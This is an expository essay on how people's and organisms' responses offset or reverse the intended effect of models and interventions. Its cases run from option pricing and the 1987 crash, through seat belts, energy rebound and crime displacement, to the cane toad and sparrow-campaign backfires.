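Suppose a share costs $100 and next month will be worth either $110 or $90. An option to buy it at $100 will then pay either $10 or nothing. If loans carry no interest, a trader can copy these payments by borrowing $45, adding $5 and buying half a share. If the share rises, the half is worth $55, which leaves $10 after the trader repays the loan. If it falls, the half is worth $45 and nothing is left. Since the copy costs $5, the option should cost $5 too. If it sold for $6, anyone could sell the option, buy the copy and keep $1 without risk.

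Real share prices move all the time, so the copy needs constant adjustment. The trader buys more of the share as it rises and sells as it falls. The Black-Scholes formula gives the cost of doing this:

price of a call = S N(d₁) − K e^(−rT) N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. The volatility σ is how much the share price fluctuates in a year. N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and N(d₁) is the fraction of a share to hold. If S and K are both $100, with one year left and no interest, the option is worth $7.97 at 20% volatility and $15.85 at 40%.

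Nobody can observe volatility directly, so traders often use the formula in reverse to find an option's implied volatility, the volatility that would produce its market price. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility.

The formula assumes that share prices never jump, that trading costs nothing, and that traders can borrow freely. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) calls the assumptions about trading conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973, when commissions were high and US rules limited borrowing to buy shares.

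### Prices move towards the formula, then away

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, a month before Black and Scholes published their option-pricing formula. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that the exchange's early prices fitted the formula even less well than those of New York's older, informal market. By the late 1970s, according to MacKenzie, the differences between the exchange's prices and the formula no longer mattered economically.

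Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, measured the formula's fit without estimating volatility. He took two options that differed only in their strike price and found the volatility that minimized the larger of the formula's two percentage errors. For options on 30 large companies' shares in 1976–78, this minimum error was about 2%. The table gives the minimum error for S&P 500 index options with strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index.

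| Year | Minimum error |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

Implied volatility began to vary much more with strike price after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in a day. In 1986 it ranged only from about 18.5% at the low strike price to 17% at the high one. By 1992 the range was 19% to 12.5%, because traders now paid much more for protection against another crash, which Rubinstein calls "crash-o-phobia".

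*Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) attributes the earlier improvement partly to the formula itself. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options that were expensive relative to others on the same share. They sold those and bought the cheaper ones, which pushed market prices towards the theoretical ones. The formula also made one of its assumptions more realistic, because professional options dealers could hedge entirely with borrowed money, despite the usual limits on borrowing, if they held roughly the number of shares that the formula prescribed.

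MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, describes what can happen when people use an economic model. Its use may not affect the outcome, as some researchers suspect of game theory in US auctions of radio spectrum. If its use does change the market, the market may come to resemble the model more, which he calls Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, or less, which he calls counterperformativity.

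Traders could not have made just any formula accurate by using it. MacKenzie argues that if Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake that doubled every price, buyers would have lost money steadily and other traders would have exploited the error. Their actual formula lasted because trading on it was profitable enough.

### Was it the formula or the exchange?

Option prices might have improved even without the formula, because the new exchange made options cheaper and easier to trade. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) compares modern options with those that New York brokers sold in the 1870s. In both periods implied volatility was usually higher than the share's actual volatility, but the gap was much larger in the 1870s. For a share with 30% volatility, Mixon estimates an implied volatility of 54% then and 36% on a modern exchange. The gap shrank as soon as the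 Chicago exchange opened, so he concludes that the exchange was the main cause and the formula a secondary one. *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton* (Chambers) adds that commodity traders between the world wars may have been able to judge fair option prices by intuition.

The timing favours Mixon's explanation for the general level of prices, since few traders can have been using the formula in the exchange's first weeks. But MacKenzie relies mainly on a separate finding, that implied volatilities came to agree across strike prices. Mixon found that they differed across strike prices in both the 1870s and 2001–2004. The near-agreement of 1986 therefore looks like the exception, although Mixon's data cover single companies and Rubinstein's cover an index.

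The explanations are easier to separate where the formula is wrong. Better trading should move prices towards what options are worth, while use of the formula should build its errors into prices. Under the formula's assumptions, a sudden crash is almost impossible, and the chance of the 29% fall in S&P 500 futures on 19 October 1987 was about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. Option prices in 1986 also included little extra for the risk of a crash, which suggests that the formula influenced them. But traders who had never lived through such a crash might have ignored the risk even without the formula. MacKenzie accepts that it is hard to be certain about such causes.

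### Portfolio insurance in 1987

In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford give the 1987 crash as their main example of hedging that undermines the model behind it. The hedging was portfolio insurance, which Rubinstein had helped to develop and sell.

A pension fund that wants to limit its losses can buy put options on its shares. Portfolio insurance instead copied the put with the same kind of trading rule that copies a call. The fund sold shares or, more often, index futures (contracts to buy or sell the value of a share index at a later date) as the market fell, and bought them back as it rose. This would cost less than a put if the market turned out calmer than option prices implied.

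The rule works only if the fund can find a buyer at close to the current price whenever it needs to sell. A single fund could reasonably assume that, but a member of the official inquiry's staff recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that funds were hedging $60–90 billion of shares this way by October 1987.

An invented example shows why the number of users matters. Suppose that insured funds sell 2% of their shares for every 1% fall in prices, and that selling 1% of all shares in the market lowers prices by 5%. If insured funds own a fraction s of the market, each 1% fall causes sales that lower prices by another 10s%. That further fall causes more sales, and so on, so an initial fall of 4% grows to 4/(1 − 10s)%.

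| Share of the market insured | Total fall after bad news worth 4% |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 4% |
| 1% | 4.4% |
| 3% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 8% | 20% |
| 10% | No limit until other buyers step in |

A planner who tested the rule on past prices would have found the 4% in the first row, because hardly anyone followed the rule in those years.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, found that the market fell by about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. Under their rules, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion over those days, but they sold less than $4 billion, so they began Monday with a backlog. That day they sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures trading excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of about $21 billion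 sold on the New York Stock Exchange.

The selling spread from futures to the stock market. When futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, other traders bought futures and sold the shares, which lowered share prices and triggered more sales by portfolio insurers. Some institutions also sold early because they expected the insurers to keep selling. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the Brady report concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse both directly and indirectly.

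The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (1988), disagreed. It argued that this cascade could at most bring futures and share prices briefly back into line, and that the cascade resulted from a general fall in prices instead of causing one. Share prices also collapsed that month in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. Insured funds held only about 3% of US shares. With that share, a 4% fall in the invented example grows to 5.7%, not 20%. For portfolio insurance to explain most of the crash, selling would have had to move prices far more than in the example. It may have done so for a few hours, because buyers couldn't tell whether the sellers were following a rule or had bad news.

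### Risk that traders create

In *Endogenous risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that arise and grow inside a system, from exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside it. They argue that endogenous risk does the most damage in financial markets. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson (2024) compares endogenous risk to poker, where a player's bets change what the others do, and exogenous risk to roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel.

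Shared risk limits can create this kind of risk. Suppose a bank limits its traders' position so that a typical day's price movement would cost at most $10 million. When prices move by 1% on a typical day, the traders can hold $1 billion. If daily movements double to 2%, they must sell half of it. One bank can do this easily, but if 50 banks have the same limit and similar positions, they must sell $25 billion at once. Their sales make prices move more, which further reduces the position each bank can hold.

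Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, therefore define the market's level of risk as the level that comes true once traders expect it and act on it, which is also how a consistent forecast is defined. In *Endogenous extreme events and the dual role of prices*, they show that such rules can produce frequent extreme price movements even when the outside shocks follow a bell curve.

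The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners included Scholes and Merton, ran into this problem in 1998. It bet that small price differences between similar assets, such as two government bonds, would shrink. At the start of the year it had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. The fund spread its bets over many countries and markets, and past data suggested that the bets would rarely all lose at once.

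Other banks and funds had made many of the same bets as Long-Term Capital Management, some of them in imitation. When Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, these firms cut their positions together. As a result, bets lost money at the same time even though they had little in common except the kind of firm that held them. Long-Term Capital Management lost more than $4 billion in a few months, and 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden collapse. More years of data from before the imitators arrived would not have revealed the danger.

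### Published predictors lose strength

Crowding can also reduce a plan's expected profit. Financial researchers have published many predictors of share returns, such as a low share price relative to the value of a company's assets. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of them beyond the years that the original studies covered. Between the end of the original data and publication, the average return from trading on them was 26% lower than in the original data. After publication, it was 58% lower than in the original data.

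The first drop can occur because researchers who test many ideas will find some that worked only by chance. McLean and Pontiff say this could explain at most 26%, since some investors may have learned of the results before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research. They support this by showing that the most profitable predictors declined most, and that returns stayed higher among shares that are risky or hard to trade.

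The size of the effect depends on the sample. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the two drops were about 10% and 35%. In 2020 Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Publication alone may therefore not be enough to remove the profits, and it may also matter how much money investors can put behind a strategy and how cheaply they can trade. The same year, Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang could not reproduce most of 452 published predictors once they gave very small companies less weight, which suggests that chance may explain more of the decline.

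### Many traders, a few AI models

Financial regulators now worry that AI models will lead many firms to trade alike. In an International Monetary Fund article, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) asks authorities to find out how closely AI trading strategies move together. Canada's securities regulators warned in their 2025 risk report that heavy reliance on a few models could make trading harder and prices more volatile, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*.

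In Britain, 75% of financial firms use some form of AI. The three largest providers supply 44% of the firms' third-party models, up from 18% in 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). This concentration doesn't show how similarly the firms trade, because one firm may use a model to answer customers' emails while another uses the same model to choose shares.

Simulations suggest that the kind of AI matters as well. In experiments that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave two kinds of AI the same financial decisions and goals. Algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to extreme episodes resembling bank runs. Language models had fewer of these episodes, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. A regulator who tested only one kind could draw the wrong conclusion about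 the other.

In December 2025 the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (2025) proposed stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and labels showing which financial products use AI. The labels would at least help regulators count the users of AI.

### What if everyone adopts the plan?

A reviewer can ask the planner to recalculate the plan's risk as more people use it, and to say how many users would make the risk unacceptable. In the portfolio insurance example, a fund that can survive an 8% fall is safe until insured funds own 5% of the market. The planner also has to say who would buy when the plan requires selling, and whether those buyers might be following the same plan.

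Finding out how many firms use the same model is harder. In 1987 no single fund could see how much the others would have to sell. The economist Sanford Grossman pointed out at the time that if the funds had bought real put options, the rising price of puts would have shown how many investors wanted protection. The funds instead relied on selling rules programmed into their computers, which gave no such signal. A regulator can add up the positions it collects from firms, but a reviewer who sees only one firm's plan doesn't have that data.

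A reviewer's approval of a model can also increase the number of firms that use it. In a longer version of his article, on interest.co.nz, Adrian warns that if supervisors favour a small set of approved AI providers, more firms may fail together. A reviewer who approves a trading model as safe for one bank should therefore estimate how many other banks will adopt it because of that approval.

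## How people's adjustments offset safety, efficiency and crime measures

In a financial market, responses to a plan can overwhelm it within hours. Elsewhere people tend to adjust more slowly, and their adjustments often cancel only part of a measure's effect. In New York, for example, returning drivers may have cancelled about a third of the toll's early gain in traffic speed.

That cancelled share is the measure's offset:

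realized effect = expected effect × (1 − offset)

The expected effect is what the measure would achieve if people did not adjust to it. With an offset of 0, the measure works as expected. An offset between 0 and 1 leaves part of the effect, and an offset of 1 leaves none. Above 1, the measure backfires and the outcome is worse than it would have been without it. Below 0, people's responses add to the benefit.

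### Safer cars and riskier driving

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In a model the economist Sam Peltzman published in 1975, drivers weigh the risk of a crash against the benefits of driving faster or less carefully, such as a shorter trip. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, who then has less reason to avoid one.

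In a hypothetical example, 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians would die on a region's roads each year without seat belts, and belts cut an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20%. If people drive as before, belts save 16 lives a year. The table shows what happens if the number of crashes also changes.

| Change in crashes | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total deaths | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
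| −5% | 60.8 | 19.0 | 79.8 | −0.26 |
| None | 64.0 | 20.0 | 84.0 | 0 |
| +10% | 70.4 | 22.0 | 92.4 | 0.53 |
| +19% | 76.2 | 23.8 | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| +25% | 80.0 | 25.0 | 105.0 | 1.31 |

With 25% more crashes, the occupants are no safer than they were without belts, and five more pedestrians die.

Peltzman's finding resembled the row with 19% more crashes. He recalled in Chicago Booth Review (2016) that he had an assistant estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. Comparing that estimate with the actual rate showed no benefit, and he concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled the gain for those inside. The abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously describes the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

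In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) disputed Peltzman's conclusion, citing research that found seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths in crashes. Peltzman had used trends in published death totals and economic variables. These totals combine deaths involving new cars with deaths involving older cars that lacked the equipment, so they can't show whether the drivers with belts were the ones hitting more pedestrians.

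The result also depends heavily on the estimate of deaths without the rules. Suppose 100 people would have died without them, engineers expected 90 deaths with them, and 95 people died. The offset is 0.5. An analyst who wrongly thought that 95 would have died without the rules would see no benefit and put the offset at 1. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used figures over time and found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger.

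Researchers later had a better comparison, because US states introduced seat-belt laws at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav studied belt use in every US jurisdiction between 1983 and 1997. They found that the laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 4% to 6%. If belts had made drivers more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, since a driver's belt doesn't protect them. They found no significant evidence of such a rise.

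Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Their updated estimate is 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a register of replications.

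Cohen and Einav's estimate of the lives saved by seat belts was still well below the US government's. More careless driving by belted drivers is only one possible explanation for the gap. The government may have overestimated how well belts protect people, or the drivers who buckle up only because of a law may differ from those who already did.

### Brakes that drivers can feel

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an argument from the 1930s that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same safety margin relative to it.

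In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested this idea on taxi drivers in Munich. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. An analysis of past crashes had predicted that ABS in every car could reduce severe crashes in Germany by 10% to 15%. In Munich, the two groups had different types of accident, but their overall accident rates did not differ. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer.

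That looks like an offset of about 1, but other research on ABS makes the explanation less certain. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lent people instrumented cars for a month with ABS and a month without. Their speed, following distance, steering and overtaking did not differ significantly. A month may be too short, though, for drivers who seldom brake hard to learn what ABS can do. The British transport laboratory TRL found more accidents among older men and women with ABS. It suggested that many drivers could not get the benefit, perhaps because they pressed the pedal less hard than younger men. If so, the forecast was wrong because it overestimated how much the brakes would help drivers, not because drivers adjusted their behaviour.

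Drivers seem most likely to compensate when they notice the protection and gain something by taking more risk. A driver can feel better brakes at every hard stop, while an airbag does nothing until a crash. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), taxis with antilock brakes followed the car in front more closely than taxis without them, but there was no such difference for airbags.

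Racing drivers have even more to gain from risk than taxi drivers. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Commuters in a queue of traffic have little opportunity to respond to a safer car by taking more risks.

Some evidence doesn't fit this pattern. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied individual drivers in Washington State and found that neither airbags nor ABS significantly reduced collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, even though few would ever have seen their airbag inflate.

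### When saving energy makes people use more

Efficiency measures have an offset too, which economists call the rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use by making steam power cheap enough for many new purposes.

If a car needs 20% less fuel per kilometre, each kilometre costs 20% less in fuel, so people drive further. How much further depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε stays constant and m is the new energy need per kilometre as a fraction of the old one, distance is multiplied by m^(−ε). Multiplying this by m gives the change in fuel use:

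new energy use = old energy use × m^(1−ε)

Here m is 0.8. With an elasticity of 0.3, people drive 7% further, and fuel use falls by 14.5% instead of 20%, an offset of 0.28. With an elasticity of 1, fuel use stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rises by 12%, so the measure backfires. For small improvements, the offset is close to the elasticity.

The extra driving is the direct rebound. The economy-wide rebound also includes responses elsewhere. Drivers may spend the money they save on flights, which use energy too. If many people need less fuel, its price falls and others buy more of it. Cheaper transport also helps firms produce and sell more.

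Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner found little support for backfire in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (2016). In a 2013 comment in *Nature*, they and Matthew Kotchen had estimated that behavioural responses cancel 5% to 30% of the intended savings, and that the total loss is no more than 60% once effects on the wider economy are included. But the three acknowledged in 2016 that economists know little about these wider effects, especially when efficiency leads to new inventions and faster growth. They also distinguished a costless improvement from one that a policy brings about. A fuel-economy rule that makes cars more expensive, for instance, leaves buyers with less money to spend on other things that use energy.

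Later estimates of the economy-wide rebound are higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings, and that many global energy models leave out much of it. In 2022, Anne Berner, Stephan Bruns and colleagues estimated it at 78% to 101% of the expected savings after two years in the United States and four European countries.

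These figures are higher than estimates of the direct rebound partly because they count more responses. They are also less certain, because researchers can compare households with and without efficient cars but can't observe the same economy without the efficiency gain. Energy use and economic output have long grown together, and the University of Sussex's *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* (2021) gives large rebounds as a possible reason. Growth also raises energy use for other reasons, so the estimate depends on how the researcher separates those from the rebound. Brockway and colleagues found that studies differed widely in their methods, their assumptions and the responses they included.

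### Cheaper AI and more electricity

AI computing looks like a current case of backfire. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

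The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the energy used per AI task has been falling by a factor of at least ten each year. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by all data centres will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. By November 2026 the agency's projection was roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

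These trends don't prove backfire, because they don't show how much electricity AI would have used without the efficiency gains. Suppose energy per task falls to a tenth in a year while the number of tasks rises 15-fold, so electricity use rises by 50%. If the number of tasks would otherwise have stayed the same, the efficiency gain caused the whole increase, and the offset is 1.56. But if better models would have tripled the number of tasks anyway, electricity use would have tripled without the gain, so the gain halved it, and the offset is 0.44.

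Demand has clearly grown for reasons other than efficiency. Models can do more than they could a year ago, and some new uses, such as video generation and agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. But some people adopted these uses only because they had become affordable, and that part of the growth is rebound. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes falling AI prices to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms, and competition can lower prices without saving electricity.

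Data from OpenRouter, through which developers buy access to many AI models, show how unstable an estimate of demand can be. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares a week in early January with one in mid-November. Paid use, measured in tokens (small pieces of text), grew 44-fold, while the average price fell 83%. If the fall in price were the only cause, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.2.

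But the published elasticity was 5.5 for the second quarter and only 1.2 for the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed, which implies an elasticity of about 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, cautions that OpenRouter is only a slice of the market and that developers dominate its use. Even within that slice, a forecast of fourth-quarter demand based on the second-quarter figure would have been far off.

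### Does crime just move around the corner?

When police patrol one street more heavily, offenders may move to the next one, which criminologists call displacement. Crime can also fall in nearby streets, which they call diffusion of benefits. If patrols prevent 40 burglaries in the target area but cause 10 more nearby, the offset is 0.25. If they instead prevent another 10 nearby, the offset is −0.25.

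Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks, lighting or cameras to make crime harder or riskier in a particular place. Across 574 observations of possible side effects, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

These percentages show how often each effect appeared, not how large it was. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" each effect, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare sizes, displacement tended to be smaller than the direct gain.

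Research on policing has produced similar findings. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), found that crime fell where police concentrated their efforts. Changes in the surrounding areas tended towards a benefit but were not statistically significant. Reviews by Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and colleagues of "hot spots" policing, which targets a few very small areas with a lot of crime, also found that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviews 43 studies of larger areas and concludes that displacement is uncommon.

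Nearby streets may benefit because offenders don't know exactly where the extra patrols stop. Many crimes also depend on a particular place, such as a bar or a car park, and the next street may not offer the same opportunity.

Displacement over longer distances is harder to rule out, since many evaluations check only a ring around the target area. If 40 burglaries moved to random places in a city with 4,000 a year, burglaries elsewhere would rise by about 1%, too little to notice. Displacement also depends on the kind of crime. In a 2016 experiment in Bogotá, Christopher Blattman and colleagues found signs that extra patrols pushed property crime onto nearby streets, but they did not find this for violent crime.

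### Putting an offset into a forecast

Most of these offsets are partial, so they more often widen the range of a forecast than make it useless. Suppose a planner expects a road-safety measure to save 100 lives a year, and the measure is worth its cost if it saves at least 40. If people's adjustments have offset between 0 and 50% of the expected benefit of similar measures, this one should save between 50 and 100 lives, and the reviewer can approve it without a more precise estimate. If the range were 50% to 120%, the result could be anywhere from 50 lives saved to 20 extra deaths, and the reviewer would have good reason to ask for a trial first.

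The range should come from people in a similar position. Munich's taxi drivers are a better guide to how delivery drivers would use new brakes than to how retired couples would. The trial also has to last long enough for people to notice the change and work out what they can gain from it. If New York's planners had stopped measuring after four months, they would not have seen the gain in speed shrink.

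The offset covers only the outcome the measure was meant to improve, so a reviewer also needs to ask who benefits from people's response and who is harmed by it. A family that spends its fuel savings on longer trips gets something it wants, even though the country saves less energy. In the seat-belt example, drivers get faster trips, but some of the extra deaths are among pedestrians, who gain nothing from the belts.

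## Ecological and evolutionary responses that defeat interventions

Plants, animals and microbes respond to interventions without knowing about the plan. In an ecological response, adding or removing one species changes the numbers of others through the food web, usually within a few seasons. In an evolutionary response, an intervention kills most of a population, and the few resistant individuals produce most of the next generation. Biologists can often work out beforehand which species eat which, but resistant individuals are harder to plan for because they may be so rare that nobody has seen one.

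### Toads against beetles

In 1935 Australia released cane toads from Hawaii in the sugar fields of Queensland, hoping they would eat the beetles whose grubs damage the cane's roots. The plan had passed plenty of review and, according to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, had the support of the sugar industry, the national science body and both the state and Commonwealth governments. A published paper also supported it, and the toads were meant to replace pesticides such as arsenic.

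Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, in *A famous failure*, found that sugar production did not increase significantly after the release of cane toads in Australia, possibly because the toads ate some of the native predators of the beetles they were meant to control. The toads are also poisonous, and many native lizards, snakes and quolls died from eating them.

Some of this was foreseeable. Much of the evidence for the toads came from Puerto Rico, where grubs had declined after toads arrived, but those years were also unusually wet. Comparing fenced fields with and without toads would have tested whether toads reduced the grubs. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the entomologist Walter Froggatt warned in 1936 that an omnivorous animal with no enemies might become "as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Queensland had recently controlled that cactus with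 a moth, but unlike the toad, the moth's caterpillars eat almost nothing else.

The speed of the invasion was harder to foresee. *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, by Shine and Phillips, describes failed attempts to predict where the toads would spread and what harm they would do. One difficulty was that the toads evolved as they spread. The fastest toads reached the edge of the range first and bred with one another there. Over 70 years the rate of spread rose about fivefold, so a forecast based on the early invasion would have underestimated how fast they spread later. Roger Downie (2023) cites breeding trials that Phillips and colleagues published in 2010, in which toads with parents from the invasion front travelled faster than those with parents from long-settled areas.

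### Sparrows and the Chinese famine

In 1958 China's Four Pests campaign set out to exterminate sparrows because they eat grain. People destroyed nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. But sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimate how much killing the sparrows reduced harvests. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they used recent bird sightings and environmental data to score each county's suitability for sparrows. They compared harvests in higher- and lower-scoring counties before and after the campaign began. A county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. They calculate that killing the sparrows caused about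 a fifth of the fall in national crop output during the famine of 1959–61, and nearly two million of the famine's estimated 16.5 to 45 million deaths.

The campaign's offset for grain was well above 1. The government made matters worse by taking more grain from the counties best suited to sparrows, which suggests it expected larger harvests there.

These figures are uncertain. Many single-year estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect, although the pooled estimate for 1958–61 is clearer. There are no records of insect numbers to confirm the mechanism. Other disastrous policies also began at the same time, though Frank and colleagues controlled for several of them, including procurement quotas and the drive to produce steel.

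Chinese scientists had predicted the direction of the effect. The biologist Zhu Xi told the government about Frederick the Great, who tried to eliminate Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import more sparrows. The government could easily have checked what the birds fed their chicks in spring. Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests in 1960, but rice and wheat harvests in the worst-affected counties did not approach their earlier levels until about 1964.

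### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Feral cats on Australia's Macquarie Island, halfway to Antarctica, killed about 60,000 seabirds a year, and rabbits stripped the vegetation. Rangers controlled the rabbits from 1978 with the myxoma virus, which causes myxomatosis, and killed the last cat in 2000. The population estimates in the table come from Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*.

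| Period | Rabbits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 355,000 | Cats, no effective virus |
| 1980s and early 1990s | Under 30,000 | Cats and regular virus releases |
| 2005 | 221,000 | No cats, virus supplies running out |
| 2010, before eradication | 136,000 | No cats, no virus releases |
| Late 2011 | Effectively none | After poison, a second virus and hunting |

In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009), the ecologist Dana Bergstrom and colleagues blamed the second rabbit boom on the removal of the cats. According to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*, they estimated that the rabbits had changed the vegetation on nearly 40% of the island, with moderate or severe changes on almost 20% of it.

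Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that rabbit control with the Myxoma virus had failed at the same time as the cats were removed. Supplies of the virus became irregular in 1999, and the last batch expired in 2002. Rabbits had also become established and later reached very high numbers while cats were present. Dowding and colleagues agreed that the damage was severe, but noted that the plants had recovered from earlier rabbit booms. They also objected to counting the later A$24 million eradication as a cost of removing the cats, since managers had long intended to deal with the rabbits.

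In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues answered that cats had plenty of seabirds to eat when the rabbits arrived, but depended mainly on rabbits by 1997. They re-ran their models with records of virus releases. In these models, removing the cats accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits with one set of counts and 40,000 with another, while changes in virus releases had little effect. But the analysis covered only 16 years, and the cats and the reliable virus supply disappeared almost together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Removing the cats probably increased rabbit numbers, but these data can't show by how much.

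In their 1996 plan, the planners recognised that rabbit numbers might rise and budgeted for more virus. Nobody knew that the laboratory would stop making it. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if the virus became unavailable, even without predicting that it would.

The next plan removed rabbits, rats and mice together. Bad weather stopped the first attempt in 2010 after helicopters had baited 8% of the island (Springer 2016, *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*). The following February, rangers released rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits, so scavenging birds had fewer poisoned carcasses to eat when baiting resumed. Hunters with dogs then killed the last 13 known rabbits and searched the island for more than two years before the government declared success in 2014.

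The plan also harmed brown skuas, large predatory seabirds that had come to rely on rabbits for food. Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, found that the density of skua nests roughly halved in the first three years, and that poison killed more skuas than planners had anticipated. Nest numbers then began to recover, but the number of chicks per nest showed little sign of doing so. The vegetation recovered strongly, and by 2024 scavenging birds were returning to their former numbers, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* (2024).

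### How far ahead ecologists can forecast

*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea of a predictability horizon to distance in space and to how distantly species are related, as well as to time. Queensland's planners relied on a forecast across space when they assumed toads would do there what they seemed to have done in Puerto Rico.

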